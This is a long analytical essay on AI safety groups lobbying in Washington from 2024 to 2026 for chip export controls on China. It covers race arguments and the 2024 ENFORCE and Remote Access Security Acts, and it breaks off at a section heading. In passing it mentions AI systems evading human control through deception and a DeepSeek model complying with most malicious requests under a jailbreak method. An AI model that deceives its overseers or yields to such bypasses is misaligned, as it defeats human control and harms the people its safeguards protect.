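# AI Safety Groups and the China Argument in Washington

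## The safety groups, their funders and the China debate they entered

Between 2024 and 2026, a handful of small AI safety groups lobbied in Washington to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control over AI systems or misuse that kills on a mass scale. A good part of their lobbying concerned China. Several backed limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers and bills to make those chips harder to smuggle. To pass these measures, they worked with China hawks, politicians and analysts who treat China as an adversary and want the United States to restrict China's power and access to technology. They often used the hawks' language too, including the race narrative, the claim that the two countries are racing to build the most powerful AI and that the United States must win. Many people in AI safety had warned against such a race for years.

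### The five groups

Four of the five main groups lobby and the fifth runs polls, a split that tax law explains. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts and many foundations cannot give to it. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts, but the group may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the broadest agenda. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4). It works on present harms and national security as well as emerging risks. Its ten principles include "maintaining America's lead" and "avoiding regulatory capture". It takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities. Its donors include Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz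 backs Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently. One of its grants to ARI, announced in *Americans for Responsible Innovation — General Support*, was $3 million over two years.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It was founded in July 2023. According to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, it took in $718,870 that year and had two employees. The group says its mission is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the country against security threats that AI might pose. Its four priorities are American chip manufacturing, the security of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), preventing malicious use, and American leadership of global cooperation on safe AI. Its director, Varun Krovi, came to the job from Capitol Hill. According to the group's *Action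 Fund Team*, he played a key role there in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, and the AI Policy Network, which lobbies. The Network is blunter than ARI or the Action Fund. Jeffrey Starr, its chief operating officer, told donors in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* that it talks to lawmakers directly about losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It had held more than two dozen private events, typically dinners, with key members of Congress over the previous year. It asks for data center security rules and transparency requirements for developers. It needed $1.17 million for lobbying in 2025 and had raised $629,000 plus pledges by the time of the appeal, all from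 individuals. Mark Beall, who had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, ran its dealings with Congress and the Trump administration.

The Institute is the richer of Colson's two organizations. In another appeal to donors, Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, it put its base budget for 2026 at $3.87 million and reported grants of $200,000 and $1.435 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances. It also claimed "substantial credit" for the more than 30 members of Congress who had by then publicly discussed AGI, superintelligence or loss of control without dismissing the subject. Because the page was written to raise money, it is weak evidence that the Institute influenced those members, though good evidence of what it was trying to do.

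The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked for the most. Its 2023 launch statement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware, and hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms. The authority could also shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. CAIP told policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it later. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that CAIP had failed to get funding from traditional donors and would close within 30 days without more money. It closed that year. Its frankness about extinction may not fully explain the closure, because a former employee also blamed hiring mistakes, and the AI Policy Network, which was about as frank, stayed open and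 took on Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first chief executive, to guide its policy work.

### Who the groups are not

Think tanks publish research, supply governments with staff and mostly leave lobbying to others. Four that recur in the chip debate are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, RAND, the Institute for Progress, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Among companies with AI products to sell, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has fought them. American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, wants to ban advanced chip sales to China. Its *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues for the ban as an "America First" strategy to keep advanced AI capacity in American and allied hands.

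These divisions are not always clear. Carson's ARI refuses corporate money, but Public First Action, a second organization he formed in 2025 with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, accepts it. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported a $20 million donation from Anthropic. Wikipedia's *Public First Action* lists export controls on AI chips among the group's causes.

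Coefficient Giving funds ARI, CSET and some of the reporting on both. Transformer, an AI policy publication that has covered these fights closely, names the foundation as its primary funder. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discloses this funding because its writer is a resident journalist at Tarbell. Transformer has nonetheless criticized the safety side, faulting it in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* for hiding election donors behind a 501(c)(4).

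### Export controls, compute and the defense bill

Export controls are government rules that forbid, or require a license for, the sale of listed goods or technology to listed countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It keeps one list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies for a license, and BIS can announce in advance that it will deny certain applications by default. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can also cover goods made overseas with American inputs or know-how. This rule let Washington stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling chips to Huawei even though the chips had never entered the United States.

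Compute suits this kind of rule because chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make, whereas an algorithm can be emailed abroad. According to American Compass, three American firms do more than 75 percent of advanced chip design. The machines that print circuits onto silicon are an even tighter bottleneck because only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the essential ones, as Saif Khan pointed out in a 2019 CSET brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*.

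BIS can tighten controls without Congress, and the next administration can loosen them just as easily. A statute lasts longer, but most bills never reach a vote. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, appeals to supporters of chip measures because it nearly always passes. A member can offer such a measure as an amendment while the House or the Senate is working on its version. Negotiators from the two chambers then merge their versions into one text, often in private, and they can drop a provision that one chamber has already approved. A small group with a few committed allies can therefore have considerable influence on the outcome, and so can a company that needs to persuade only the negotiators.

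### The controls of October 2022

The first Trump administration supplied the tools for later export controls. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 it closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives the best account of what followed, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

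Two institutions outside the executive branch, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and CSET, were working out how to use these powers. Congress had created the commission, which recommended export controls on China in 2021. At CSET, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra co-authored reports on controlling the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, as had CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They worked across the National Security Council and the White House science office, with instructions given during the transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. Biden signed off in early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip, and China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added urgency. In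 September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, stated the aim: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

The rules, released on October 7, required licenses to export advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers to China. Chinese-owned factories that made chips above set technical thresholds faced a presumption of denial, and Americans needed a license to give certain Chinese factories any help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses as reasons for the rules, but did not mention loss of control over AI.

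The AI safety world's links to this work are documented in both funding and careers. Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. A later agreement took CSET's total funding above $100 million for 2019 to 2025, and CSET still called Open Philanthropy its main funder. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had come from Open Philanthropy. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls, and Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, named CSET and the commission as the two most influential outside institutions. Open Philanthropy was also paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Fortune (2023), which summarized an investigation by Politico.

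The motive for the controls is less clear. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to "compute governance", the idea in AI safety circles that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development, and stresses Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET. That is an inference from what people read and who funded them. Transformer also holds that concern about AGI partly drove the containment strategy, but in its chronology key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came after the October rules. The officials in The Wire China's account talked about military power and the American lead, and the account does not mention Open Philanthropy.

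CSET's published advice also differed from the rule. Khan's 2019 brief proposed denying China chipmaking machines so that it would keep depending on imported American and allied chips. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise proposed barring advanced equipment but placing only "targeted" controls on chips. The administration cut off the best chips as well, a step The Wire China describes as an extension of the original plan. The documentary link between CSET and the controls is therefore strong for equipment and weaker for AI chips, although former CSET staff helped design both. No public document shows Open Philanthropy asking for either set of controls.

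### Why a race looked dangerous

The foundation's stated reasons for creating CSET suggested the opposite. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* said that national security policymakers were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents. It listed arms-race dynamics among the possible dangers of advanced AI and warned that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse."

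This fear rests on the incentive to skip safety tests. Suppose two developers are level, and each could spend three months testing a new system before release. If both test, neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other gains a three-month lead. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests whatever it expects its rival to do, and the first powerful system to arrive is one that nobody has checked. The temptation grows with the size of the prize, and even more if each side believes that whoever comes second loses everything. A government can order two companies in its own country to test, but no authority can order two rival states to do so, and neither state can easily see whether the other is keeping a promise to be careful. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent supporter of chip controls, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could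 create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", as quoted in The Cairo Review.

People in AI safety disagreed about whether chip controls contributed to that race or slowed one side down.

### When "safety" became a bad word

By 2024 the groups had a more immediate problem, because licensing of advanced AI, which was central to CAIP's program, was losing support in Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House AI task force, had rejected it that spring. Opponents of a California bill to require safety testing warned that it would give China the lead. After Donald Trump returned to office, the word "safety" itself became a liability. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later, Axios reported that the administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute,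 a new testing body within the Commerce Department, in its mass firings of probationary employees. It was not clear whether officials objected to the institute's work or found its recent hires easy to dismiss. Obernolte already planned to reintroduce a bill to remove "safety" from the institute's name, but the administration renamed it first. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* gives the new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

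The groups' defense of the institute shows how they adapted their arguments. Carson said that losing its technical staff would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI". Green-Lowe of CAIP made a more traditional argument, that the cuts would damage the government's capacity to address critical safety concerns, though Fortune (2025) ran it under the heading "A gift to China". Carson may well have been sincere, since American leadership is among ARI's published principles, but this was also the argument Republicans were most likely to listen to in February 2025.

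China still brought the parties together. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. The chairman of the House select committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote jointly to the Commerce Department in support of wider chip controls and cosponsored a bill to strengthen its powers. But not all bipartisan pairs favored tighter controls. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) described another, the senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, who thought "draconian restrictions" would cede ground to China. The White House was also moving away from the hawks' position. In August 2025 it reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, which left Congress as the better place to look for allies.

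## Why a safety group might want to keep chips from China, and why others objected

Someone who fears a race to build powerful AI can still want to keep advanced chips out of China, for four reasons. One concerns the number of people able to build dangerous systems. The other three concern time, bargaining power and political allies, and they depend on American politicians later doing something they have not promised to do.

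### Fewer builders

Each company or government that can build a dangerous AI system raises the chance that someone will build one carelessly or use it to kill. Building one takes many advanced chips. If export controls keep those chips from some potential builders, the risk falls for everyone, including people in China.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Substack essay by someone who works on the controls, defends this argument against Zilan Qian. Qian had objected that Americans damage safety work with Chinese researchers by presenting the controls as part of AI safety. The writer concedes that the argument gives a reason to want fewer AI builders but no reason why they should be American, and that researchers who miss this wrongly assume Chinese colleagues will want to help. The writer would ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power through the cloud, with some monitoring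 for dangerous uses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a cloud provider can cut off a tenant at once, while a company that owns its chips can train model after model. He still thought that large-scale renting would eventually have to stop.

By this argument alone, chip controls would bring only a modest benefit. Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company able to build models at or near the frontier, so perfect controls would have removed one builder out of four to six. More Chinese companies are competing now, but chip controls on China do nothing to limit the American ones.

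### A lead that somebody has to spend

The safety argument for chip controls is mostly about time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI legislation were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he took this as a reason for chip controls. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves it less time to be careful. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still lead by a year and a half. Amodei added that the plan "may be futile".

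Amodei returned to the idea in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the lead a "buffer" that democracies could use to build AI more carefully, while a common legal framework restrained the race among their own companies. He thought the controls could provide a few years at most, because China would eventually build its own chips. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect powerful AI soon, as Amodei does, although he would refuse to sell the chips even if he expected it later.

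The weak premise is that anyone will use the lead to be more careful, since export controls do not require it. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic proposed locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly to avoid a close race. It also gave evidence that Chinese developers were less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. US government testers had found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the figures are still relevant to who should be ahead.

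Yet in that paper Anthropic asked only for policies to close loopholes in the controls, stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and promote exports of American AI. None of these would require an American company to use even a week of the lead for testing. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones. But he had already conceded in *The Adolescence of Technology* that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and "judicious regulation". If a safety group secures the controls without the regulation, companies will decide how to use the extra time.

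### The entente and the suicide race

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had made the lead part of a larger plan he called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War.

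In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark read "scaling quickly" as a polite term for racing to AGI. He argued that if the West pursued the entente, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners on safety. Since researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, whoever got there first would probably build something nobody could control. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because the winner would lose along with everyone else, whereas the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser.

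He proposed going full speed ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs. Each country would set safety standards for its own market out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of its safety. Once Washington and Beijing had each adopted such rules, they would have a reason to harmonize them and press other countries to follow.

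Tegmark's reply weakens the case for the entente more than the case for chip controls. A government could withhold chips from China without scaling quickly at home, and he says little about that option. The first step of his argument is also a prediction about Beijing, and he offers no evidence for it from Chinese policy. But he is right that the entente requires democracies to be both fast and careful, and that taking more care would slow them down. A commenter under the essay identified a deeper disagreement about which outcome to fear more. People who mainly fear losing control of AI will side with Tegmark, while those who think permanent authoritarian rule is more likely will find Amodei's plan easier to accept.

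By June 2026 Amodei had revised the plan. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wanted the coalition to coordinate its safety rules as well as its chip supply, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. Critics still objected to starting with a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* faulted Amodei for repeatedly invoking nuclear weapons while leaving universal participation for later. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the division between democracies and autocracies. It argues that other countries should worry about whether a state is "aggressive", since a government can repress its own people without threatening anyone else's. Amodei's answer is that a country with a large enough advantage in AI could dominate those without it, and that China has the clearest path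 to such power among autocracies. This is a reason to worry about China's capability, but it doesn't establish how Beijing would use it.

### Leverage and goodwill

Controls might also help bring about an agreement with China. Beijing wants advanced chips, and the United States and its allies decide who gets them, so Washington could offer access in return for limits on dangerous AI. Checks on where chips are might later help each side verify the deal. Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to bring "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, among other issues.

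This works only if Washington is prepared to trade, because a chip restriction has bargaining value only if China believes it might end. But ending it to win a treaty would shrink the lead that the previous argument relies on. The leverage also fades as China's own chips improve. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an expert comment published by Wired-Gov in 2026, makes the related point that American hardware controls will not, on their own, stop China from developing advanced AI.

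The goodwill argument is that a safety group that helps a hawkish office with a chip bill gets meetings and earns the office's trust. When the group later brings a bill on testing or incident reporting, it can take it to people who already trust it. This assumes that trust earned on a bill that restricts China will carry over to one that restricts American companies, which may not hold. A member of Congress who supports chip controls to win the race has a reason to oppose testing if he thinks it will slow the American side. Amodei is more hopeful, and lists both pre-release testing and chip controls among issues with "common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". Voters may well like both, but that does not mean that helping an office with one will win its vote for the other.

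The two arguments also conflict, because hawks who want China to stay behind permanently are poor allies for a plan to restore its access to chips as part of a deal.

### What the controls might provoke

People in the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, saw the risks of the export controls early. On October 14, 2022, a week after the Biden administration announced the controls, Stephen Clare asked how they would affect the risk of global catastrophe in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He did not say whether the policy was good. He could not tell whether the controls would hold China back by years or by decades, and he thought they might eventually spur a powerful Chinese AI industry with no ties to America's.

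Clare thought cutting the chip trade could make war more likely, because two countries that no longer depend on each other for critical goods lose less by fighting. But it could make war less likely if the danger comes when a rising power overtakes the leading one, because it would delay that moment. He also asked whether the dispute would harm cooperation on pandemics and climate change. One commenter admired the competence of the new rules. Another thought China would take them as a sign that it was in an arms race and invest even more.

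CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described the economic argument behind the worry about Chinese chips, which was that Chinese designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve enough without customers. Shutting Nvidia out would give them those customers. The October rules partly met this objection, because they also restricted chip design software, manufacturing machines and the parts for making those machines. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the policy was working, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. It also pointed out that Beijing had been investing heavily in chips since well before 2022. That makes it hard to blame the controls for China's wish to be self-sufficient, though they may have made the effort more urgent.

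In a later thread by Ben West on the same forum, participants argued about what the movement had been trying to do. One remembered CSET, the Georgetown think tank, as firmly against escalation. Its early research had shown that China was less advanced in AI than many people in Washington believed, and the participant said effective altruists had helped with this because false fears made an arms race more likely. Others answered that export controls were about as hawkish as policy gets. One called them "a declaration of hostility" and concluded that anyone who backed them must find an arms race acceptable. The first participant agreed that the work on controls was less clearly calming than CSET's other work, but said some people had liked it because it set China back without necessarily speeding up the United States.

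These recollections provide little evidence of CSET's actual influence. They do show that someone could support the controls as an alternative to racing, though Beijing might not recognize the distinction.

Ales Ziegler made the fullest argument for the other order of events in *alesziegler's Quick takes*, a set of posts on the forum written after the Trump administration had partly lifted the controls. Ziegler reasoned that if superintelligence might be near, the world needs an international pause, which requires trust. China's leaders remember a "century of humiliation" by more advanced powers and will not sign a deal that keeps them behind. Any workable deal would therefore set the same ceiling for both countries. The larger America's lead, the more it would have to give up to accept that ceiling, so successful controls make a deal harder to sell in Washington as well as in Beijing. Ziegler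 suggested that this might be why the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

Ziegler would begin by offering Beijing a joint framework for regulating AI. Washington would impose controls only if China refused, and would explicitly tie them to the refusal, as it tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. Another forum user replied that easing the controls unilaterally probably wouldn't make a deal much more likely, and that controls would be very useful in the more likely case that no deal was reached. The user also pointed out that no individual gets to decide which plan a government tries first. Ziegler answered that America already had plenty of leverage over China, while trust was scarce, and that lifting a hostile measure would restore some of that trust.

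The groups lobbying between 2024 and 2026 could not ask for talks before controls, since the controls already existed. But they could still have asked the government to say what China would have to do to get the controls lifted, which was also part of Ziegler's proposal. Stating those conditions would make the leverage argument more credible.

### Arguing from a premise one does not hold

A safety group can think that racing is a terrible idea and still tell a hawk that chip controls will help win the race. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, argued this way in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* in May 2025, after the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden rule on where American chips could go. He accused the government of being determined "to lose the AI race in the name of winning the AI race". If it was going to put winning first, he wrote,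 it should at least try to win. He also said he disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of humanity's survival and control of its future.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments under Mowshowitz's post. He thought that urging the government to really win was the opposite of what would encourage cooperation between countries. He called the mistake "jumping down the slippery slope" and thought it surprisingly common in AI safety. People who reason abstractly see that everyone is sliding toward some bad outcome, and become almost offended when somebody fails to slide. Ngo admitted to feeling a little of this himself. If your opponents are failing at something you do not want them to do, he asked, why correct them? He retold an old joke about an engineer at the guillotine who, after the blade jams for two other prisoners and they go free, tells the executioners what is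 wrong with their machine.

A commenter called orthonormal defended the post as a conditional argument. In orthonormal's account, Mowshowitz is writing for people in government who want America to build superintelligence quickly, before China does, but who oppose restricting the spread of chips. He favors the restrictions and can show these readers that their own goal implies them, without endorsing that goal, which he rejects. His belief that nobody should build superintelligence soon also supports restricting chips, but an argument from that belief would not move these readers.

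Orthonormal is right about the logic, and right that Mowshowitz was being honest, because he told readers where he disagreed with them. But this defense covers only conclusions that both sets of premises support, such as restricting chips. Mowshowitz also complained that the government was cutting support for the nuclear power that American data centers needed and making it harder for AI companies to recruit foreign talent. Ngo's joke fits these complaints rather well, because wanting to win the race is a reason to fix both problems, while wanting nobody to build superintelligence soon is not, whatever other merits nuclear power and immigration have.

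Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, made a similar distinction. Ruthenis wrote that mistakes that speed up other countries without slowing America are plainly bad, but that anyone who wants more time should welcome mistakes that only slow America. Ruthenis was even tempted to count chip sales to China as a good mistake, reasoning that other countries would use the chips less effectively. Ruthenis thought the best argument against this was that keeping chips in Western hands would make a future ban on AGI research easier to negotiate or enforce, but would have given up that advantage for a few more years.

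Ngo was also right that a conditional argument leaves the listener's belief in the race unchanged, and it may give the listener another reason to act on that belief. Mowshowitz's readers could see his disclaimer a few lines away. But a lobbyist who tells a member of Congress "we must beat China, so pass this bill" and leaves out the disclaimer is no longer making a conditional argument. The member hears somebody from AI safety agree that the race must be won. Some advocates do believe this, including Amodei, who has long argued that democracies must stay ahead.

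### When controls would help on balance

The value of chip controls depends on how the United States uses its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world without controls is worth 0, and that controls are worth +10 if the United States uses the lead for safety and -6 if they only speed up the race. If *p* is the chance that it uses the lead for safety, the expected value of the controls is 10*p* - 6(1 - *p*), or 16*p* - 6. This is positive when *p* is above 6/16, or 37.5 percent. A supporter can therefore favor the controls while thinking the United States probably won't use the lead for safety.

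Different premises give different thresholds, as the table shows. All of its figures are invented too.

| Premise | Value if the lead goes to safety | Value if it only speeds the race | Controls help if *p* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | +10 | -6 | 37.5% |
| Having fewer builders is worth 3 points either way | +13 | -3 | 18.8% |
| China would race almost as hard without the controls | +10 | -2 | 16.7% |
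| Lost trust costs 2 points either way | +8 | -8 | 50% |
| China's own chips arrive early and halve the benefit | +5 | -6 | 54.5% |

Ziegler's and Ngo's objections affect different parts of this calculation. Ziegler's point about trust raises the threshold, because the damage to a possible agreement occurs however Washington uses the lead. Ngo's objection is that the race argument could lower *p*. Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that the lead goes to safety when groups argue for controls on safety grounds, but only a 30 percent chance when they argue that America must win, because lawmakers persuaded by the second argument resist anything that might slow American companies. In the starting case, the same controls are then worth +1.2 with the first argument and -1.2 with the second. But if hawks who came to trust a safety group through its work on chips later voted for testing, *p* would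 rise, and the race language might have done more good than harm.

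## The 2024 bills on AI models and cloud access, and the diffusion rule

The October 2022 export controls covered chips and the equipment for making them. An American company could still sell a finished AI model to a Chinese buyer, and a Chinese company could still rent controlled chips through the cloud. In 2024, House members tried to restrict model sales with the ENFORCE Act and cloud access with the Remote Access Security Act. The Biden administration then regulated some of the same transactions through the diffusion rule of January 2025. ARI supported all three measures and argued for them mainly as ways to stop China.

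### Licenses for AI models

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act on May 8, 2024. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House select committee on China, cosponsored it. McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and said it would determine whether America remained the leading superpower, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). He said BIS could block exports of the best chips but had no clear authority over the AI systems trained on them.

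Exporting a model mostly means sending its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) pointed out that the most advanced models would soon cost billions of dollars to produce and almost nothing to move across a border.

The bill would have let BIS require a license to export a "covered" AI system. BIS could also have controlled what Americans did to help others build or use one. In a summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee gave the example of making an American lab carry out security checks before working with a lab linked to the Chinese military. BIS would not have had to use either power.

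The bill mattered for AI safety because of how it defined a covered system. In the text archived by AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), the definition included any system with capabilities that posed a serious risk to national security. The bill gave three examples: making weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or obtain, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A system could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards. It could also qualify if someone could foreseeably modify it to have such capabilities. This definition would have applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own, which the bill required it to do within a year.

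The third example describes loss of control in the language of export law. To apply the definition, BIS would have had to learn what the most advanced models could do, by testing them or getting test results from their developers. Obernolte of the House AI task force had rejected licensing for advanced AI that spring, but McCaul's committee voted 43 to 3 on May 22 for a bill that would have let a federal agency require licenses to export it.

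But the license would have applied to exports. A company could have trained a dangerous model and sold it to American customers without asking BIS, and the bill did not require testing or incident reports. One clause would have let the government require licenses for "other activities" that might support a covered system's design or development. An administration might have tried to stretch that clause to cover work inside the United States, though the committee's examples all involved foreign labs or buyers.

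ARI regarded the ENFORCE Act as an AI safeguard. Its spokesman Chris MacKenzie announced in *ARI Recognizes 2024 Responsible AI Champions* (2024) that ARI had named McCaul one of four "Responsible AI Champions" for 2024, partly for the bill. But in the announcement ARI described the bill as a way to keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries and did not mention the clause on human control.

A safety group could also have presented a ban on exporting models as a form of caution. TIME reported on a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, in which 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. Three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The question made caution attractive by describing it as a way to keep dangerous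 tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Still, the poll gave lobbyists evidence that voters could support export restrictions without wanting a race.

### Renting chips through the cloud

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act. Export law covered the shipment of a chip but did not explicitly cover its use from another country. A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips in, say, a Singapore data center and train a model without importing any hardware. The bill would have let BIS regulate this access as it regulates exports.

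The bill would have let BIS restrict remote access for uses that might seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The examples in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) included training a model that could escape human control, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Lawler exaggerated when he told the House that the bill would prohibit all exports of advanced chips through the cloud, because BIS would still have had to decide what to restrict.

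The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by unanimous consent in May, according to Open States. The House passed it by voice vote on September 9, so there is no count of individual votes. It went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day, and Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152* lists no later action. The ENFORCE Act, by contrast, had no action after the committee vote in May, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act*.

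ARI kept pushing for the cloud bill after the November election. In MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen*, it listed 12 bipartisan AI bills that Congress could pass by the end of the year. The list included the Remote Access Security Act but not the ENFORCE Act, although both had cleared committee with bipartisan support. ARI did not explain the choice, but the Remote Access Security Act had already passed the House, which made it easier to finish. Senate Republicans then abandoned a broader effort to pass AI legislation that year, Axios (2024) reported. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, though a later version of the cloud bill was introduced in the next one.

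### The objections

The software industry opposed any licensing of AI models. McCaul had argued that America needed the bill to stay ahead, but in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) told his committee that licensing would delay American releases and give an opening to foreign companies with weaker safety practices. SIIA added that models were hard to license because developers keep changing them, and that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended controls on hardware but not on models. It asked Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute and let an existing reporting process for powerful models mature before considering further measures.

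Civil liberties groups had a narrower complaint. The ACLU (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute warned that BIS could use the bill to effectively ban publishing AI systems online. Putting a model online makes it available abroad, which can count as an export. Existing rules exempted published software only if people could pass it on without restriction, so a developer who released a model for research only, or prohibited harmful uses, might not qualify for the exemption.

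The four groups also raised the First Amendment, because a federal appeals court had held that source code is protected speech and the bill covered whole AI systems, including their code. They objected that the three listed dangers were only examples, which left the definition open-ended, and said they knew of no evidence beyond speculation that AI appreciably increased those dangers. They wanted Congress to tell BIS that the exemption for published software also covered open AI systems.

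McCaul answered at the committee vote that the bill would not affect open-source models, but the bill as he introduced it did not include that assurance. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* quoted a journalist's warning that, without explicit protection, developers might be afraid to upload a model in case somebody in China downloaded it.

### The letter of September 18

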